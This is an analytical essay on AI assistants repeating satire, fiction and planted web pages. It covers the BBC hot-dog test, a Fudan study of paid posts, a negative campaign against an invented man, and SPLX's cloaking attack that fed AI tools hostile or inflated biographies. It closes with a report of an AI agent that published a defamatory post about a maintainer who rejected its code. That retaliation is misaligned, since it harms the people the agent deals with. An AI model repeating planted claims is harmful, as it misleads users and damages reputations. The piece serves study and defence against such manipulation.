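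A test of AI assistants would also need whole web pages instead of single lines, with the dates wherever the sites put them. The old page should appear both with and without the announcement of a successor, because a search might return either combination. Some questions should name the person and others the office. The prompts should be those that real assistants use, since the instruction alone doubled the error rate in medicine. Without such a test, neither 30% nor 91% can be taken as an estimate of how often assistants name the wrong mayor.

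## A comedian's column reported as fact about Elon Musk

Expiry dates on web pages don't prevent errors caused by satire. On 4 June 2025, during the European broadcasters' test of four assistants, Radio France asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that he had "allegedly" done so, and first cited a lewd joke from a comedian's radio slot as evidence.

At a celebration of Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, Musk slapped his chest and raised his right arm diagonally upward, twice. Critics compared the gesture to the Nazi salute, and Musk accused them of "dirty tricks", as Nolan (2025) reported for *Fortune*. Historians disagree about its significance, according to Euronews' *Did Musk do a 'Nazi' salute* (2025). Gemini mentioned neither Musk's response nor the historians' disagreement. The Radio France journalist who scored the answer said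 it had "zero context, nothing".

### What listeners knew and the answer left out

The joke came from *Charline explose les faits* ("Charline explodes the facts"), a programme by the comedian Charline Vanhoenacker. In the 2024–25 season it aired at 9:46 from Monday to Thursday on France Inter, a Radio France station. Regular listeners know she is a comedian and can tell from her delivery that she is joking.

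Gemini kept the broadcaster's name and the programme's title, which is a hint that the column was comedy. It put the joke, a double entendre about Musk's raised arm, in quotation marks. But it left out Vanhoenacker's surname, her profession and any word such as "humour" or "satire".

Looking up the programme might not have turned up that word either. France Inter's press kit for the season described the slot as Vanhoenacker's view of the news, "avec des surprises" (with surprises), and didn't mention humour in that entry. The following season's kit lists the programme under the heading "De l'humour et des surprises" (humour and surprises). French listeners hardly need the label, so the station has little reason to repeat it everywhere.

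A transcript of a radio column also leaves out the voice, pauses and any laughter that could signal a joke. The EBU and BBC don't say what text Gemini received, but Gemini described the segment as broadcast on YouTube, so it may have worked from captions. That could partly explain a misquotation the EBU and BBC found, in which Gemini changed the tense of one line and added "non, non" to the end. Vanhoenacker may have spoken the extra words and Radio France may have removed them from its transcript, though this wouldn't explain the change of tense.

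Gemini's only link led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. The second half of the answer, a claim about Musk's political motives, came from a Wikipedia page that Gemini named but didn't link to. Wikipedia's editors had attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Gemini left out the attribution to media outlets and credited the claim to the Wikipedia page.

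Gemini's answer was still closer to its source than some news reports suggested. *Artificial Intelligence not reliable news source, European media study says* (2025), an AFP story carried by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, reported simply that Gemini "responded that" the joke was true, although Gemini had attributed the line to the segment. Few readers would have taken the pun literally. The harm is that the answer used a joke as evidence for a grave accusation against a living person and offered little other evidence.

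A second case from the same study is less sensational but probably more misleading. When Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column. It wrote that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can now provoke hostility, and even shame in the owner. The rest of the answer was factual, and nothing marked this part as satire. Gemini's quotation kept enough of the comedian's tone to make a reader suspicious, whereas Perplexity's paraphrase made the joke read like a serious remark about French society.

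### Why the broadcaster's name makes it worse

A reader who doesn't know the programme will probably take "Radio France" to mean its newsroom. The journalist who scored the Musk answer objected that Gemini was conveying false information "using the name of Radio France". In separate BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors. People may not act as they tell a survey they would, but the broadcaster could still lose trust because of an answer it didn't write.

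Asked the same question, Perplexity cited another broadcaster for a statement that broadcaster had not made. It found nothing about the gesture on the website of GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, but concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" (GPB's web address), Musk had not made the salute.

Gemini probably used Radio France's name partly because the test asked for the broadcaster's own sources, and Radio France's version seems to have left out the usual "where possible". Someone who asked the question without that request might have got a news report instead. But the prompt is a poor explanation for Perplexity's answer to the same question from the Dutch broadcaster NOS. According to the EBU's toolkit, that answer linked to De Speld, a Dutch satirical news site, without mentioning that it is satirical.

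A filter that blocks known satirical domains would have caught De Speld but not Vanhoenacker's segment, because Radio France publishes her jokes alongside its reporting. A system that scores domains for reliability would rate the jokes as highly as the reporting. YouTube's domain is an even weaker guide, since the site hosts news reports, comedy and many other kinds of video. A system would need to identify the genre of each programme to exclude the segment and keep the news. The same problem arises when newspapers publish humour columns and April Fools' stories under their own names.

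### Jokes and fiction in other AI summaries

The basketball player Klay Thompson was the subject of a more damaging claim in April 2024. Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, generated a news item falsely reporting that people had accused him of vandalising houses in Sacramento with bricks and that authorities were investigating. Thompson had just missed all ten of his shots in a game there, and basketball fans call a badly missed shot a "brick". The item was fifth among X's trending stories when a reporter saw it, according to Engadget's *X's AI bot is so dumb it can't tell the difference* (2024).

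Engadget concluded that Grok had taken the slang literally. However, Sportskeeda (2024) reported that several satirical basketball accounts had already been joking about Thompson committing vandalism. Grok may therefore have repeated an existing joke more or less faithfully rather than misread a slang word. Neither outlet had the posts that Grok used, so both explanations remain possible.

Thompson's case also differs from Musk's because nobody had asked about him. X showed the accusation to anyone looking at its trending stories, with a small-print note to verify Grok's output. Fans then posted sarcastic confirmations, which a system that writes news from users' posts could easily treat as further evidence.

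In May 2024, soon after its wide release, Google's AI Overviews feature gave its best-known bad answers, which recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) traces these answers to joking Reddit posts and articles in the American satirical newspaper *The Onion*. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs". Google responded to the bad answers by limiting satirical content in the summaries.

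Two years later, in June 2026, Harrison Dupré's Futurism article *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* reported that AI Overviews had presented at least 20 entries from the SCP Foundation as fact. The SCP Foundation is a collaborative horror-writing project whose contributors describe invented monsters in the style of research files. One Overview described a severed head that walks on the seabed and named the dead man, also fictional, whom dental records had supposedly identified. Another described a toaster that makes people speak of it in the first person, and the Overview was written in the first person too.

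Some of the Overviews used words such as "lore" or "universe", but very few called the entries fictional. The SCP site's prominent disclaimer had no visible effect on most of these summaries.

Harrison Dupré doesn't report how many searches she tried, so the 20 cases don't give an error rate. They were also hard to repeat. When the technology site Digital Trends retried the searches, some Overviews labelled the entities as fictional, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026). WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* adds that later checks failed to reproduce the Overview about the head, and that AI Mode, Google's separate chat-style search, correctly labelled that entry as fiction. Google may have fixed part of the problem, or its answers may vary between searches.

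Harrison Dupré acknowledges that most people who search for an SCP code probably know the entries are fiction. They may even prefer an answer from inside the story, as someone who asks where Sherlock Holmes lived wants to hear "Baker Street". But the Overview about the head also directed readers to an "official" document for further details, which would not help a child find out whether the creature exists.

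### A test with encyclopedias, forums and fan fiction

These incidents don't show whether the models mistook the jokes and stories for fact or recognised them and used them anyway. Ahdritz and Kleiman's experiment addresses this question. The name of their test stands for Synthetic Media Literacy, with "synthetic" referring to the fact that a language model wrote most of the documents.

The researchers had GPT-4o imitate seven kinds of source: *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and rambling anonymous texts. The documents described 600 invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so the models could not have learned about them in training. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a mother in a short story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.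 Each document came with a web address, and the prompts warned the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

The models had three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document among irrelevant ones answered the question, and the models were supposed to abstain. In the second, a reliable document gave a slightly different answer, and they were supposed to follow it. In the third, they summarized a reliable and an unreliable document, each containing a fact the other lacked, and were supposed to leave out the unreliable document's fact.

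None of the seven sources is a satirical newspaper. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe 4chan as known partly for satire, but they don't say how many of the imitation posts contained jokes. The fan fiction is a clearer test because all of it is made up of stories. The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction, with or without a reliable encyclopedia article.

| Model | Question, fan fiction only | Question, conflicting documents | Summary of both documents |
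| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When the encyclopedia contradicted the story, they nearly always followed the encyclopedia, so they could evidently tell the two apart. When given only the story, o3 answered from it almost every time. When given only a 4chan post, o3 still failed 99.2% of the time, but Gemini failed 37.3% of the time, about half its rate for fan fiction. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked directly which sources were better, all the models could answer correctly.

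In one summary, Gemini did not follow its own judgement about a source. In its intermediate steps, it described a document as creative writing, to be used "with caution". Its draft then alluded to a grant programme that existed only in the story, and the final summary named the programme.

The first task is the closest to a question about a little-known person. If a humour column about camel-drawn buses is the only page on Jane Doe's transport policy, the assistant has no council minutes to use instead. But the 99.8% is not an estimate of how often an assistant would repeat the column. The invented facts were ordinary numbers, and a model might well repeat an absurd claim about camels less often. The scoring also required models to abstain, so a reply that gave the budget and openly credited it to a short story would probably have counted as a failure, even though it would mislead nobody.

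A smaller experiment used real articles that mention real people. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters reports with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, mostly from 2016 and 2017. They then inserted a harmless contradiction about someone named in both, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8% of the time and Gemini 24.0%. Gemini's failures included the 22% of cases in which it answered "I don't know", so it seems to have repeated the unreliable version very rarely. When prompted for an explanation, it often described Reuters as the more trustworthy source but still did not choose a version. Although that is a poor response to a question about a shirt, it would be reasonable if the contradiction concerned an accusation.

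These models all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Size alone made little difference within the Gemma and Llama families. Reasoning helped, but much less with summaries than with direct contradictions, and an assistant summarises when someone asks who a person is.

### Satire in search results

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a search-connected assistant real satirical news pages and counts how often it repeats their claims, though some studies cover parts of the problem.

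*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, includes one on satire but gives the model no web pages. The test takes a collection of satirical questions and answers, puts each question to the model as if it were serious, and checks whether the model repeats the satirical answer as fact. *Phare* separates questions that contain a made-up event from serious questions that happen to have a joke answer in circulation. The Musk question is of the second kind, so its wording doesn't indicate satire to the model.

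An older test shows that a model can mistake satire for news when it isn't told the name of the publication. In *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), a report from a 2023 summer school, researchers gave ChatGPT 50 headlines from *The Onion* and 50 from *HuffPost* in random order, without naming the sources. ChatGPT took 22 of the *Onion* headlines for serious news. It also judged 7 of the *HuffPost* headlines to be sarcastic, so using it as a filter would have removed some real news. Current models are far stronger, and many will have seen famous *Onion* headlines in training, but they are less likely to have seen a joke that a local columnist published last week.

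*Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024) is the closest experiment to satire in a search system. It added about a million sarcastic passages to a large collection of texts. These passages had a mocking tone, which is different from the invented events of a satirical news story. They made up only 4.5% of the collection but ranked first in 9.7% to 16.2% of searches, depending on the search method. They were usually about something else rather than sarcastic versions of the correct passage. A sarcastic passage harmed the model's answers much more when it was placed before the correct passage than after it.

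## Invented facts planted on ordinary web pages: the BBC test and a ten-platform measurement

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He had invented the contest behind the ranking and put himself first. Less than 24 hours later, Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT repeated the ranking when he asked about the subject, but Claude did not.

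Germain's article was as silly as the radio joke about Elon Musk, but it was a planted source because he wrote it to find out whether assistants would repeat it. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a *Scientific American* podcast, he told Pierre-Louis that a search consultant had said companies were promoting themselves this way, and that he chose his subject because he wanted a false claim that would be funny and harmless. The real colleagues on his list had agreed to be included, and he made up the others.

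### How the assistants presented the claim

Germain's website gets little traffic, and he spent 20 minutes on the article. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes his account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Despite that title, the assistants must have found such a new page by searching. Some of their answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. Germain then edited the page to say it wasn't, and for a while the assistants seemed to take the claim more seriously. A statement about whether a page is satire therefore helps only when the author is honest.

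It isn't clear why Claude did better. According to Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026), a Spanish-language summary of the BBC report, assistants from other companies such as Anthropic suspected a joke and declined to go into detail. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* leaves open the possibility that Claude was slower to pick up the page. If its search never returned the article, we can't infer anything about its judgement from its answer.

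Readers could see from a link to Germain's site where the claim came from, but not that nobody else had made it. Infobae reports that the assistants cited his post as a reliable source although they had found no independent reference. A careful human researcher would have mentioned that. When Gizmodo later repeated the question and pressed ChatGPT for real data, ChatGPT replied that the claim came mainly from "a single misleading or humorous source". So it could describe the weakness of the evidence when pressed, much as the models in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test could tell good sources from bad ones when asked directly. But other pages had exposed the hoax by then, and ChatGPT may only have been repeating what they said.

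Google and OpenAI acknowledged to the BBC that their tools make mistakes. According to Infobae, Google added that its filters keep 99% of results free of spam, and OpenAI said it has procedures to detect and stop manipulation. Google's figure is self-reported and covers results as a whole. Few people search for hot-dog-eating journalists or for any particular private person, so answers about them could often be wrong without much effect on that percentage.

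### A question that no other page answers

Germain had picked a subject with no competing pages, and when Gizmodo checked Google's data on search interest in it, it found a flat line. His test therefore shows what can happen in a data void, where the planted page is the only one that answers the question, but not that a blog post can overturn a well-documented fact. Germain told Pierre-Louis something similar, that AI should do well on Plato's ideas because there are "a million sources and they all say the same thing". The test covered only a couple of topics, so it doesn't measure how often AI tools adopt planted claims.

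Yet Germain is not obscure. Many accurate pages cover his journalism, but none contradicted the article, because nobody had any reason to write that he doesn't compete at eating hot dogs. A long, accurate online record can leave a person with no protection against a claim about something new. If a website named Jane Doe, the invented architect, as a regional rowing champion, her firm's website and the council's minutes could both be correct without mentioning rowing.

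Once other people had written about the contest, the answers became less predictable. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a rival page that put her first in a later, equally fictional contest, but at least one assistant went on naming Germain. He guesses that this was because more pages now repeated his claim, including the BBC article in which he called it false. Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overview no longer named him and correctly answered that no prominent technology journalist is known for this. ChatGPT had no data but still listed four of the biggest names in technology reporting as "hypothetical" champions.

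Germain had also written a page about made-up traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. Pierre-Louis searched for them during the podcast, after the BBC had published its story, and an AI Overview described two of them and named the cities where they supposedly worked. The hot-dog answer may have improved only because journalists or Google's staff had dealt with that particular claim, whereas nobody had yet written an article saying that the officers didn't exist.

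### A company website with apparently fictional executives

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, came across a more elaborate invention by accident and described it in July 2026. Shortly before publishing an investigation into a Texas refinery startup, its reporters looked up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, another company that the startup's chief executive had incorporated. The company legally exists, but everything on its website appears to be fictional. The site claimed more than 850 employees and storage facilities in six international hubs. It also had biographies of senior executives, but the reporters found no trace of the executives they looked up.

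They also rang the phone numbers, which were dead, and found the Texas ones listed elsewhere for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The links to the executives' LinkedIn profiles didn't work. A leftover note in the page's code and the domain's registration record pointed to an AI website builder that costs $2.99 a month.

Google's AI Overviews presented the company as real. When a reporter searched for an award that the company claimed to have won, the Overview listed the company among the "recent notable recipients". Someone who only wanted to know about the award could have come away believing the company was real. The answers that ProPublica quotes are about the company, not its executives, so they are only indirect evidence about people. But anyone who asked an assistant about one of those executives would have got either an answer based on the company's website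 or no answer.

Google replied that AI Overviews give reliable information for the vast majority of queries, but that for "uncommon search terms like these" there might be no high-quality page that matches. The name of almost any private person is also an uncommon search term. Google's reply is a fair description of a data void, but it doesn't explain why Google showed a confident summary instead of no summary.

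The website's creator and purpose are unknown. ProPublica considers three possibilities: somebody malicious found the company's registration and built a site around it, a test site went online by mistake, or somebody wanted a particular reader to believe it. A lawyer for the refinery startup denied any connection with the site and demanded that it stop using the startup's address. The hosting company took the site down after the reporters asked about it. The site may not be a planted source in the strict sense, but an assistant that relied on it would still have misled its users.

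False claims that people make about themselves for human readers can also reach AI answers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports on a criminal case in Oregon against two men whom investigators accuse of defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. One of them allegedly posed on social media as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to court papers, search engines and AI "occasionally" identified him as a real player. He also allegedly posted screenshots of an AI Overview that repeated the claim. Neither the charges nor the news reports establish guilt.

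If the allegations are correct, better evidence was available in this case, because the team publishes a list of its players. But an assistant would have to look for the list and notice that his name is missing, which is harder than repeating a profile that gives his name and his supposed team in the same sentence. The word "occasionally" suggests that some answers were correct.

### How markers tie an answer to a post

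These cases can't show how widespread the problem is, partly because journalists seldom write about a false page that no assistant repeated. In an October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai measured it more systematically across ten American and Chinese platforms.

They began with 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and opinions. In March 2026 they put each question once to every platform and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. The 20 most cited sites accounted for between 20.5% and 70.8% of citations, depending on the platform. Of the ten sites that each platform cited most, between six and ten accepted posts from the public. This doesn't make the sites unreliable, and most posts on them have nothing to do with manipulation. But moderators judge posts by the site's own rules, and an assistant may later present those posts as evidence.

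The team then published its own posts and checked whether the answers drew on them. This is hard to prove, since some other page might contain the same claim. Liu and colleagues therefore used markers, which are details that appear nowhere else, such as the name of an invented institute or an oddly exact figure. One set of posts described an invented protocol for spacecraft that supposedly reduced a problem in fuel tanks by 94.7%. If an answer about the protocol contains that figure a few days later, it almost certainly drew on the posts, even if it doesn't link to them.

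This works only if the platforms knew nothing about the subject beforehand. Before publishing, the team therefore asked all ten about it and calculated a "prior knowledge density":

PKD = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10

S₁ is 1 if the first platform already made at least one specific claim about the topic and 0 if it didn't, and the other platforms are scored the same way. The team required an average below 0.05. One platform making a specific claim would have raised it to 0.1, so in practice none of the ten could make any. For topics that people already discuss online, the researchers applied the same test to the markers instead. They also ran ordinary web searches for the markers. Two researchers judged possible paraphrases and counted a marker as absent if they couldn't agree.

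A marker shows where a statement came from, but not whether the assistant presented it as true. An answer that quoted the 94.7% figure to cast doubt on it would still count, so the share of answers with a marker is not an adoption rate. That share could also understate the posts' influence, because an assistant might describe the protocol as real but leave out the figure.

### What the ten platforms cited and repeated

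In April 2026 the team published 27 posts on three topics across nine publishing sites. Every day for a week, it asked each platform five questions on each topic. Eight of the ten platforms cited a post about the invented protocol at least once, but two Chinese platforms, DeepSeek and Qwen, never did. The figures in the table below are calculated from the study's percentages and start from the day each platform first cited a post about the protocol. Doubao, Kimi, Wenxin and Yuanbao are Chinese assistants.

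| Platform | Answers counted | Cited a planted post | Contained a marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Doubao | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| Kimi | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Wenxin | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The headline figure of eight in ten is based on a low threshold, since one citation in a week was enough to count. ChatGPT and Google's AI cited the posts fairly often but rarely repeated their distinctive details, and Perplexity and Yuanbao never repeated them. A link to a false page is less harmful than a false sentence in the answer, but a reader may well take the link as evidence that the protocol is real.

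The posts did much worse when they had to compete with other pages. Asked whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, three platforms cited a post, and 3 of the 85 answers counted contained a marker. Three platforms also cited a post about an invented keyboard, which competed with real ones, and 4 of 85 answers contained a marker. This fits the BBC test, but Liu and colleagues point out that the topics and question types also differed, so competition may not be the only cause.

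They repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a television show, a bookshop and a theme park, and published three posts about each. Within a week, nine of the ten appeared on at least one platform. About 32% of the 2,100 answers cited a post and 29% contained a marker, which suggests that the assistants mostly repeated what they cited on these everyday subjects. The tenth topic apparently did not appear because the platforms misread its name and found pages about something else. A planted page about a person with a common name might fail in the same way, or the assistant might apply the claim to someone else with that name.

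None of the topics was a person. For ethical reasons, the team excluded claims about identifiable people, along with subjects such as health, investment and elections. An assistant might treat a claim about a living person more cautiously than one about a bookshop, but the study didn't test this. Germain's example of the police officers suggests that assistants don't give a claim special scrutiny merely because it is about people, at least when it is harmless.

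The false claims also outlasted their sources. The team deleted the 27 posts after eleven days and kept asking its daily questions for four more. Citations became rarer, but Doubao still cited the deleted posts about the protocol, and several other platforms did so at a low level. The assistants were probably using stored copies or an outdated index. Someone who persuades a website to remove a false page about them may therefore have to wait before the claim disappears from AI answers, though four days of measurements can't show how long.

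### Why one article succeeded and forty posts failed

A comparison of publishing sites by Liu and colleagues seems to conflict with the BBC test, in which Germain needed only one article on his own website and less than a day. The researchers wrote a pair of matching articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that the platforms often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site showed up first. The weakest of the rarely cited sites was a blog the researchers hosted themselves, where they published 40 posts. After a week, no platform had cited any of them.

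The difference in subject is the most likely explanation for the different results. The destinations are real places, so the blog had to outrank other pages about them, while no other pages covered Germain's contest. His website may also have helped, since a BBC journalist's site has probably been online for some time and has links from other sites, which may not be true of an experimental blog. He could ask about the exact subject of his article, while the researchers asked more general questions about visiting a place. Google and OpenAI may also have changed their systems in the weeks between the tests.

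The existing data can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't put an invented subject on their own blog and Germain didn't write about a real place. Still, the 40 ignored posts count against some of the broader claims about the BBC test. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian summary of the BBC's May 2026 follow-up, says that manipulating a chatbot can be as simple as publishing one well-written blog post almost anywhere online, but in the Fudan tests the choice of site made a large difference.

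In the same article, search experts say that AI tools often take an answer from a single web page or social media post. One of them, Lily Ray, gave Germain his original tip and runs a consultancy that advises clients on AI search, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the hula-hooping police are an example of what she describes. When only one page answers a question, the assistant's answer depends mainly on whether its search finds that page, and a page on a personal website can be enough.

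### Paying for a place in the answers

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing or rewriting web content so that AI assistants cite or repeat it. It is now a commercial service. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-speaking one. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Some providers claimed a handful of clients and one claimed more than 800, but the researchers could not verify these numbers. It is also unclear how many providers offer to place posts across several public sites, because the count is three in the study's text and six in its table of providers.

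Much of this is ordinary marketing, and a paid page can be entirely true. Companies commonly publish blog posts that rank their own products above competitors'. Germain told Pierre-Louis about a study, without naming it, in which ChatGPT cited such a post in roughly 44% of cases when asked which product is best. Gizmodo mentions a more harmful example from his reporting, in which AI answers repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its products have no side effects.

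The same method works for people who sell their services, and Germain gives the example of choosing a lawyer. A lawyer who publishes a ranking with herself at the top isn't necessarily lying, but an assistant may repeat the ranking as if it were independent advice.

To test whether a GEO service worked, Liu and colleagues bought the cheapest package from one provider for $14. They posed as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication on a topic they had invented. Within 28 minutes of confirming the payment, the provider had delivered 13 posts on five public sites, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, 88 minutes after payment, Doubao cited one of the posts in an answer that contained the markers, which no platform had mentioned before the purchase.

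This was a single purchase on a topic without competition, and the package targeted the Chinese web. It shows that a paid post can reach an answer this quickly, but not how often this happens. Citations may also grow more slowly than the number of posts. In a separate test, twenty posts received about five times as many citations as one, but the comparison is rough because each number of posts was tested on a different topic.

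Doubao's users could not have known that somebody had paid for the post. An AI answer usually shows a page's address, but not who owns the account or why they published it. Even researchers can't identify paid content from the text alone, and Liu and colleagues advise against labelling a page as paid without outside evidence. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies have since come to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

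The 13 posts were also harder to remove than to buy. The researchers could delete everything they had published from their own accounts, but they could only ask the provider and the publishing sites to take down the provider's posts. They did not assume that these requests had worked.

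## Pages planted to damage a person

The hot-dog contest and the posts that Liu and colleagues bought for $14 harmed nobody, because the people behind them chose harmless subjects. After the BBC test, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned that someone could use the same method to damage a reputation, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. Two companies have tried this on invented people, and in both tests at least one assistant repeated the accusations. There is good evidence that damaging pages about real people exist, but much less that assistants have repeated them.

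### An invented man with a bad reputation

The marketing agency Reboot Online invented a man called Fred Brazeal and published false accusations against him. *Negative GEO experiment*, an undated report by the agency's search director, Sissons, describes the method and results. Before publishing, the agency repeatedly asked several models about Brazeal and searched Google for his name, and found nothing of substance. It then shortlisted ten established websites and placed its pages on "a small number" of them. The pages read like ordinary biographies but accused Brazeal of manipulative marketing and mentioned legal action against him.

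A tracking service asked 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, the same questions about Brazeal several times a day. The first citations took several weeks to appear, whereas Germain's hot-dog ranking had taken less than a day. Only Perplexity and ChatGPT cited the pages. The other models never mentioned Brazeal, although the agency kept checking for months.

Perplexity consistently cited the pages and included the accusations in its description of Brazeal, hedging them with phrases such as "is reported as". This wording is literally accurate because the pages did report the accusations, and the answer would pass Rashkin and colleagues' test of attribution. But most readers would take it to mean that a journalist had investigated the accusations, when only the agency's staff had reported them.

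ChatGPT also mentioned the accusations, but it questioned the websites' credibility and pointed out that no mainstream outlet supported the claims. This is clearly better, but it could still hurt a real person in Brazeal's position. An employer who reads that an applicant has been accused of fraud may well choose someone else, even if the answer adds that no reliable source confirms it. But if an assistant left the accusation out, an employer who later found the page in an ordinary search would have no warning about its credibility. The better answer probably depends on whether the user has already heard the accusation. If they only asked who Brazeal is, leaving it out seems fairer.

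ChatGPT's reason for doubt would also apply to many true statements about private people, since no mainstream outlet has written about most of them. If Jane Doe, the invented architect, had won a small regional prize that only her professional body's website mentioned, an assistant applying this standard consistently would call the prize unverified. It would make more sense to require independent confirmation for accusations than for prizes, because a mistake about an accusation does more harm.

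Sissons doesn't say how many answers the agency collected or what share of them repeated the accusations, so the experiment gives no adoption rate. The figure of two out of 11 refers to systems rather than answers. The other nine systems may never have found the pages, the tracking service may have queried them without web search, or they may have found the pages and ignored them. Only the last explanation would show good judgement. Sissons also says that ChatGPT's warnings appeared in both search and non-search answers, which is slightly puzzling. Without search, ChatGPT could discuss Brazeal only if the test pages had reached its training data, so perhaps it was searching in those cases after all.

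Brazeal was also the easiest kind of target, because he had no other record and every page about him was the agency's own. A planted page about a real person with a modest online presence would have to compete with an employer's website, a professional register and perhaps some local news. Those pages would help with a general question such as "Who is she?", but if the user asked whether anyone had ever sued her, they would probably help as little as the accurate pages about Germain did against his invented contest.

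Reboot Online sells generative engine optimisation, so it benefits if people believe that the threat is real and that its services are the remedy. The report concludes that authoritative press coverage heavily influences how models treat such claims, and it advertises a service for obtaining that coverage. But the experiment didn't test this, because Brazeal had no press coverage. Testing it would have required a second invented person with the same accusations and some favourable news articles. Still, the agency reported some findings that go against its commercial interest. It included the models that never responded, although leaving them out would have made the threat look larger, and it says that the tactic is hard to scale.

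### A biography that only AI tools could read

In October 2025 the AI security company SPLX published a test website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. Unlike the agency's pages, which looked the same to everyone, the site showed human visitors a pleasant professional biography and AI tools a hostile one. According to SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, and other AI tools repeated the hostile version, describing her as unethical and not worth hiring. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity warned that anything was wrong.

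Search engines have dealt with this trick, known as cloaking, for many years. One of the SPLX engineers told CyberScoop (*OpenAI's Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content*) that Google removes pages that use it, but that he had found no explicit rule against it in OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's questions, and it may have changed its rules or its browser in the year since.

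Cloaking undermines the usual advice to open the source and check it. A user who reads the accusations and then clicks the link finds a harmless biography, and will probably conclude that the assistant made the accusations up, as the SPLX engineer expected. The person described would also find nothing to complain about on the website, and if she reported the answer to the AI company, its staff might open the page and see nothing wrong either. To find the cause, someone would need a record of the text that the assistant received, which was also missing for the wrong answers about the pope.

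A model that has read only one version of a page can't detect the inconsistency that SPLX faults the tools for missing. The company that runs the assistant would have to fetch the page a second time as an ordinary visitor and compare the two versions. But the model could have detected that a designer's own website described her as a saboteur, which is strange because people don't usually publish such things about themselves.

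That oddity also limits how far the test applies to real attacks. SPLX owned the website and had invented the person, so there were no other pages about her. Someone attacking a real designer would need assistants to find the planted page and give it more weight than the designer's own site. SPLX sells protection against this kind of manipulation, and it doesn't report how many times it asked each tool.

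In its second test, SPLX asked Atlas to score five invented job applicants out of 100. When the model read the résumés that human visitors see, one applicant scored 26 and came last. When it read the web pages, which gave AI tools an inflated version of her résumé, she scored 88 and came first. The other four scores didn't change. SPLX reports only one set of scores per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a 62-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The applicant with 78 points fell from first place to second, although every statement about her was true. A planted page about one person can therefore lose another person a job.

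### An AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh, an engineer in Denver, is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used open-source program for drawing graphs. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to the project. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave agents working with little supervision. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in every contribution. The agent then published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice, hypocrisy and fear of competition.

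In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that the agent looked into his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, then presented made-up details alongside what it had found. Its explanation of his motives was false, because he was applying a general policy and had set the task aside for beginners who wanted to learn how to contribute.

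Shambaugh told WTOP, a Washington radio station, that a day later the post was on the first page of Google results for his name. In his follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. The estimate is his impression of comments about himself, not a survey. He noticed that people usually took the agent's side when someone had linked directly to its blog, and less often when they had read his account or the full discussion of the code.

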